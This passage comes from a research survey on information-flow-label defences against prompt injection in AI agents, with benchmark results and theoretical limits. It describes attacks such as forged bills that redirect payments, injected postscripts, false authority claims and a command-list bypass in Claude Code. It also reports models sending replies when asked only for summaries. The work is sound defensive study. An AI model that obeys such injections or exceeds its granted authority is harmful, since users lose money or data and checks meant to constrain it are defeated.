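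They therefore simulated an attacker whose injections always succeed. ELBA reads data by passing it to a subagent along with a task. In the modified version, whenever the data contains the marker AgentDojo puts before an injection, the harness deletes the task and passes only the data. The attacker's text is then the subagent's whole prompt. They ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model, for a total of 735 runs per model.

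| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 successes in the 2,940 protected runs because the agent had opened a fixed web address, but the researchers read all 29 records and found no violation. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to the proofs' assumption that the attacker can make the model do anything. It is also the best evidence that label checks stop attacks that would otherwise work, though it covers only the five attacker goals in the Slack suite.

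The policies also reduced how many of the user's tasks the agent completed. Under forced attack, the completion rate across the four models was 73% with policies off and 44% with them on. Without an attack, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies off, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them on. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 with policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. ELBA does better because it can react to what it reads, but this takes more queries, and its runs took about three times as long as CaMeL's. Garby and colleagues quote similar results from an earlier version of the work, when the library was called TypeGuard. Turning policies on reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

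Odersky and colleagues moved all four AgentDojo suites to TACIT, their Scala system, without changing the user tasks or the attacks. They report that TACIT blocked all but one injection, with utility roughly comparable to CaMeL's. Garby and colleagues put the size of the test at 963 trials with each of two models. They also point out that with both TACIT and the Haskell library, the model writes code in stages, after reading untrusted data, so no attack fails merely because the plan was written before the data was read. But attacks can also fail because the model ignores them, as the Slack results show, so we can't tell from one successful injection in 1,926 trials how many attacks the types stopped.

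### Comparing scores from different papers

Garby and colleagues warn that comparisons between these numbers, such as TACIT's one failure against Randori's two, are only indicative, because the papers use different suites, models, attacks and numbers of repetitions. Randori's rates come from three runs of each banking task, the FIDES rates from averages of five runs on four suites, and most of the ELBA rates from single attempts on Slack.

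The choice of labels and policies probably matters more, since AgentDojo comes with neither. Costa and colleagues based their integrity labels on the same attacks they then tested. Randori endorses account numbers it reads from files, while FIDES doesn't check the label on an account number at all. Each of these choices raises utility by allowing something a stricter policy would refuse, and a benchmark score doesn't show which policy produced it. A fairer comparison would apply the same policy to every agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest standardising policies this way, using existing libraries such as LIO.

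The figures for CaMeL are a partial exception, because two teams ran it alongside their own agents on the same tasks. But its result with checks on, 18 of 48 banking runs, depends on the policies that came with it, so it is hard to say how much of the gap to Randori comes from the design and how much from stricter policies.

### Counting the times a person must step in

A refusal needn't end the task, because the harness can ask Alice to approve the action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons ignored this. Those comparisons scored protected agents on what they could do without human help, and compared them with unprotected agents whose every action went ahead. But products don't usually give agents such freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking,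 but asks the user to approve the others. Labels can reduce these requests, because the harness has to ask only about actions that would break the policy.

One proposed measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. A second, TCR@*k*, is the proportion of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 10 approvals, and fails the fourth. The total is 11 approvals, TCR@0 is 25%, and TCR@1 is 50%.

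The paper also presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. Before the model reads untrusted text that has been hidden from it, it must explain why it needs to and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

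These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels more than double what an agent can do on its own, which reverses the impression from the earlier utility figures. With a second model, o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with 36.8 approvals, or roughly one approval for every two completed tasks. Prudentia completed 73.2% with 19.2 approvals, or roughly one for every four.

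Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated GitLab and Reddit pages in a browser. Injections diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia resisted all of them and needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model, because its planner never read the injected text. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. An agent can do either without reading anything untrusted, so the test is close to the best case for the method.

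No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted tool calls that broke the policy and assumed that a user would approve the legitimate ones and stop the harmful ones. They also left out failed tasks. Agents often repeated a refused request many times in those tasks, and the researchers assumed that a person would soon abandon them. Real users might answer more requests than the table shows, and might answer them carelessly. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

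One endorsement may be harder for Alice to judge correctly than ten approvals. She sees the specific action each time she approves one, but when she endorses an email she vouches for all of it, and anything the model does because of that email then counts as trusted. If she misses the postscript, the agent can cancel her meeting without asking again.

### What products do now

All the attack tests in this section use simulated accounts, websites or files, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against agents in daily use. Microsoft documents label tracking for developers, and Odersky and colleagues have released TACIT as open-source software that existing agents can connect to. The papers describe mostly coarser protections in widely used products. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Chrome browser restricts which websites an agent may read or modify, and coding agents such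 as Claude Code combine a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use, with rules about permitted commands and requests for approval.

Rules that match the text of a command are easy to get wrong. According to a March 2026 bug report cited by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones, so a forbidden command could run if it came second. They also note that a rule against reading a file does nothing if the agent can open the file with Python.

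## Where guarantees about influence stop

Two general objections can be raised against every system described so far, however well it does in tests. The first, that nobody can prove anything about an agent because nobody can specify what a language model will do, is wrong. Much of the second is right. It is that the proofs, even if valid, concern the wrong thing, because a label records only where data came from, while Alice cares whether her agent does what she meant.

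### Proofs that hold for any model

Premise by premise, the objection about specification is:

1. To prove something about a system, one needs a specification of every part that can affect the result.
2. A language model affects almost everything an agent does.
3. Nobody has a specification of what a language model will output.
4. Therefore nobody can prove anything about an agent.

Premises 2 and 3 are true, but premise 1 is false, because a proof can cover every possible behaviour of a part instead of specifying one. For example, memory protection in a processor keeps one program from overwriting another's memory whatever instructions the program contains, so a proof that the protection works doesn't need to describe the programs.

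The theorems about LLMbda treat the model similarly. They require only that the probabilities of its responses to a conversation are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, and Garby and colleagues assume nothing about the parser. The theorems therefore hold for a model that ignores every injected prompt, one that follows them all, and one that an attacker designed. Dongol's theorems also hold when the attacker decides which text the model follows.

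The proof needs so little because it doesn't depend on predicting the model's responses. It compares each run with a cut-down version of the program, which stops any computation whose label becomes untrusted and replaces it with an empty record. Suppose two runs differ only in Bob's email. While the conversation is trusted, the model receives the same messages in both runs, so its responses have the same probabilities. Once the conversation is untrusted, the cut-down program ignores the responses. Its trusted results therefore have the same distribution in both runs. This distribution gives each trusted result at least as high a probability as the real program does in either run, as compatibility requires.

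Suppose that any email with an exclamation mark makes Alice's model write a program that pays a stranger. That program runs under an untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted arguments rejects the call. Garby and colleagues write that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond what the checks in the tool library allow.

The objection is right, though, that these theorems only limit influence. A model that answers every request with gibberish satisfies them all, so they can't show that Alice's reminder will ever go out.

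### Labels and meaning

The objection about meaning is harder to answer:

1. Alice wants her agent's actions to match her intent.
2. She expresses her intent in natural language, and so do the people whose emails and files she refers to, so whether an action matches depends on what these texts mean.
3. A label records which sources influenced a value and who may learn it, but not what the value means.
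4. Therefore a check on labels cannot guarantee that the agent's actions match Alice's intent.

This argument is valid. A policy's verdict depends only on what the harness gives it: the tool, the labels and perhaps some values it can compare, such as an amount. If these are the same in two situations, the policy gives the same verdict in both. If Alice wants the action in only one of them, the verdict must be wrong in one of them. The reminder and the cancellation are such a pair under any policy that checks only the labels and the recipient.

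Premise 2 is too strong, however, because part of what Alice wants doesn't depend on meaning. She may want her agent never to pay an account she hasn't paid before, or never to send her calendar outside her company. Ordinary code can check both rules. How much this leaves unchecked depends on the request.

### The replaced bill

Suppose Alice saves a bill from her landlord and asks her agent to pay as the file instructs. An attacker who can write to the folder replaces the file with a bill in the same format but with the attacker's account number. The new file contains nothing unusual for a bill, and the agent pays the attacker because Alice told it to follow the file.

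If the program doesn't endorse what it reads, the account number stays untrusted and the payment tool rejects it. Whoever wrote the file then can't choose where the money goes, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent can't pay the legitimate bill either. If the program does endorse the number, the tool pays the attacker. The integrity theorem no longer applies, and the remaining guarantee covers Alice's secrets. The two bills have the same labels, so a label-based policy has to accept both or reject both.

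Both of Randori's failures in the AgentDojo tests were of this kind. Garby and colleagues consider the attack out of scope for information-flow control, because to stop it and still pay legitimate bills, an agent would have to read the file and judge it suspicious. They report that CaMeL's designers also exclude this case from their threat model.

The harness can do better with information from outside the file. If the landlord signs his bills digitally, the harness can check the signature and label a genuine bill trusted, so the label again depends on where the bill came from. A list of accounts that Alice has paid before would also work, but neither method helps with the first bill from a new plumber.

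An injection can be a factual claim instead of an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores this statement will refuse legitimate refunds, while one that believes it will pay anyone who writes the same sentence.

### Words that only Alice reads

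Suppose Alice asks for a summary of three emails, and one contains an injected instruction for the quarantined model to leave out a warning from her bank. The model follows it, so Alice doesn't find out about the warning. The planner still makes the same tool calls as it would have without the injection. The theorem guarantees that the injection can change only untrusted results, and the summary is untrusted, so the guarantee holds.

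Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that change only text. In one of AgentDojo's travel attacks, the injected prompt tells the model to recommend a place as gorgeous and well worth a visit. They don't count this as a successful injection, because it changes no tool call and leaks nothing. They point out that the reply is still correctly labeled untrusted, so an application could mark it on the screen or block it. Blocking such replies would also stop Alice from getting honest summaries of her email. Marking them would let her read the summaries, but almost everything an email assistant reports comes from emails, so she would probably soon ignore the mark.

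Labels can help more if the planner takes them into account. One AgentDojo task asks for a password reset link from the user's mailbox, and FIDES failed to return the right one because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that returns only links from trusted addresses.

Labels also don't track a false statement that Alice reads and acts on herself. If the summary wrongly says that Bob has called off the meeting, she may tell her agent to cancel the room. The harness treats this instruction as trusted because she typed it, and has no record that untrusted text led her to it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a similar loss inside agents, called provenance laundering. A retrieved document contains a guess, a summary omits the uncertainty, and later steps base an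 analysis and a recommendation on that summary. A label can keep the list of sources through all these steps, but it doesn't record how certain their claims were.

### Pasted text and shared documents

The theorems also take the labels as given. Costa and colleagues by default label everything in the user's message trusted and public. Suppose Alice pastes printer setup advice from a website into her request and asks the agent to follow it. If an attacker has added a line to that advice, the line is now labeled trusted. Noninterference compares runs with different untrusted inputs, so it doesn't cover this line, and the agent can act on it without failing any check. The default label can also expose secrets. If Alice pastes in a letter from her doctor, the letter is labeled public, and the confidentiality policy will allow the agent to send it to anyone.

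A harness could give pasted text its own label, but Alice sometimes pastes text because she agrees with it, such as a list of jobs she and a colleague drew up. Whether she is vouching for the text or only showing it to the agent again depends on meaning.

Shared documents cause a similar problem. If an integrity label is the set of possible authors, a plan that Alice, Bob and a contractor can all edit has the label {Alice, Bob, contractor}. A policy that trusts only Alice and Bob must reject the whole plan, including the paragraphs Alice wrote. If the harness labels the plan by its owner, Alice, the contractor's paragraphs count as hers. The theorem is true in either case, but with the owner's label it gives no protection against the contractor.

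Current products use coarse labels. In its work with GitHub, Microsoft labels the contents of public repositories untrusted and those of private repositories trusted. This is a sensible guess about who can write to each, but an employee might copy a customer's bug report into a private repository, and any injected prompt in the report would then be labeled trusted. Microsoft acknowledges that tool results often mix data from several sources, and its format allows a separate label for each field. That works well for a list of emails, but it can't separate the contributions of two people who edited the same sentence.

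A single message from one author can also contain several requests, only some of which the user has authorised. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, permission for one request carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

A system could correct overly strict labels automatically by relabeling a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it dilutes the guarantees. The proof would still be correct, but the protection would be no better than the detector.

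### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also make mistakes when it has read only Alice's request. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. Because no untrusted input is involved, the integrity checks all pass and noninterference gives no protection. Microsoft therefore advises developers to assume that a model's mistake can do anything that a user's prompt can. Mistakes also accumulate. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, each agent in a chain of *n* is right 94.3% of the time, so if their errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability 0.943ⁿ, or about 56% for ten agents.

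Confidentiality labels catch some of these mistakes, as they do with the sales figures Marco may not see. But Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows any message the agent wrote in a trusted context, without checking whether every member of the channel may read it. The policy makes that check only in other contexts. The reasoning is that no injected prompt can have caused a disclosure from a trusted context. If the model picks the wrong channel, however, the message still goes out.

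Models also exceed the authority that users give them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. One email in each pair claims that the user's assistant already has authority to reply, while the other is neutral. They then gave models a tool for sending email and asked either for a summary alone or for replies as well. When the user wanted only a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version of the model trained to resist injected prompts did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore explains little of the problem. (Some of the neutral emails do say that an automatic reply would be fine, so the models weren't entirely unprompted.)

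A harness that requires a trusted choice of tool would block a reply that the model decided on after reading the email. But its labels don't distinguish "summarise my legal emails" from "reply to my legal emails", because both requests are trusted and public. If the planner misreads the request before it opens any email, its decision to reply is trusted. To prevent this, something other than the model has to turn Alice's request into permissions. For example, she might tick a box that makes the session read-only.

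Endorsement has the same difficulty. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely. Randori's planner chooses its endorsements before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't request an endorsement, but a careless planner may still endorse in advance whatever the attacker later supplies.

### The failures that several systems share

Garby and colleagues compare Randori's failures with those in other papers. CaMeL's own evaluation found two successful injections. In one, a document directed a payment. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews to the user word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the reply contained the attacker's phrase. The same scoring rule explains TACIT's single failure and one of the injections that Costa and colleagues discounted. Garby and colleagues conclude that the same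 few failures remain in four independent systems, and that these mark the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences rather than a weakness in any one design.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only Randori and CaMeL share the payment failure, and Randori ran only on the banking suite, so it could not have shown the hotel review failure. All four systems were also tested on the same benchmark, which has only a few dozen attacker goals. But the conclusion doesn't depend on how many systems agree, because the two bills show why a policy based on labels can't do better. The hotel case also depends on meaning, since comparing strings can't distinguish an agent that reports a recommendation from one that makes it. A user who asks for reviews wants to read them, so an honest answer and a successful attack can be the same text.

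### Impossibility results and their assumptions

Several papers argue that no model or detector can reliably separate instructions from data, but each argument depends on particular assumptions, so a better model or detector might still do it.

Bhattarai and Vu assume that trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens, and that the system decides which is which from the content alone. They conclude that some attacker-written text will pass as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. This is clear if the attacker can write exactly what a trusted source would have written, since no function can give different answers to the same input. For other cases, they give only a proof sketch, in which they assert that attackers can cross any learned boundary but don't really show it. The theorem doesn't apply if trusted software outside the model attaches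 an unforgeable tag to each piece of text.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider what happens inside the model. They make three assumptions: trusted and untrusted text share the same internal representations, nothing enforces a boundary between them, and decisions such as whether to authorise a tool come out of the same computation. Suppose that an internal state is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. Then even the best possible guess about its origin is wrong with probability

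½(1 − TV).

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.98, the best guess is wrong 1% of the time. The distributions clearly overlap for individual words, because the model starts from the same representation of "the" whoever wrote it. The paper assumes, without proof, that there is also some overlap in the later states that combine a word with its context, which are the ones that matter for decisions.

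Their main theorem concerns semantic-faithful control, a property a model has if rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes such a decision. They argue that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee this, partly because finite training can't certify behaviour on infinitely many wordings. A model that refuses every request trivially has the property, so the theorem seems to limit what training can certify rather than show that every model fails. The property also allows decisions to depend on what untrusted text means. The postscript changes the meaning of Bob's email, so a model could have the property and still cancel the meeting. Like Bhattarai and Vu, Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which an external policy engine makes the decisions.

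*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is about filters that inspect a prompt before the model receives it. For any model, the paper constructs a second model and a way of disguising harmful prompts. The second model responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as the original would to the plain one, but a filter much faster than the model can hardly distinguish disguised prompts from ordinary ones. The disguise is secure under a cryptographic assumption about time-lock puzzles, which take a long computation to open; roughly, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. Ordinary prompts must also be varied enough to hide a disguised one. The theorem leaves open whether a filter as slow as the model could work, and it doesn't show that the models in use can read the disguise.

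Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can block every attack based on a false context without also blocking some legitimate actions. They assume the agent has the same evidence whether a claim is true or false, as with the travel refund. The argument would not apply if the harness could check with the department head. They also tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector made by Meta, on their 8,400 emails. Given one email that claimed authority and one neutral email, the two versions rated the one claiming authority as more suspicious 43% and 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This is unsurprising, because an email alone can't show whether the user has granted the authority it claims.

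The goal is also unclear. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) lists a precise definition of instruction–data separation as an open research question, and warns that attackers can use an optimiser to find exceptions to any separation that is only probabilistic. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), even separation would probably not be enough, because untrusted data can corrupt a tool's arguments when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a forged bill can supply the wrong account number for a payment.

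### Limiting the consequences

None of these results rules out guarantees from checks outside the model, and Bhattarai and Vu argue that agents need such checks. They claim that their design provides authorization security, meaning the agent never does anything its policy forbids, but not overall safety, meaning it does no harm. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a deterministic program allows or denies it, and other trusted code carries out allowed actions. If that program is correct and every action has to go through it, nothing the model outputs can cause a forbidden action. An injected prompt can still lead the model to propose a bad action, and an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

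Such limits are valuable because they also apply to attacks and mistakes nobody has foreseen. Suppose Alice's payment tool pays only accounts she has paid before, and at most £200 a day. If the agent follows a forged bill, misreads her request or endorses something carelessly, she can lose at most £200 a day, and only to accounts she has paid before. The tool enforces both limits without interpreting any documents.

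Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that nobody can write the right policy, because deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe leads to undecidable problems. They reply that the program only has to enforce rules that people have written, and that blocking some legitimate actions is acceptable. That answers the theoretical point, but the agent may become much less useful. They propose blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reducing task success by less than 10%, whereas the task completion rate of FIDES with o1 and policy checks was 23 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Strict rules also limit an agent more when its work depends on people its user has not dealt with before. For example, a tool that pays only known accounts can pay Alice's rent, but she would have to approve a new plumber's bill herself.
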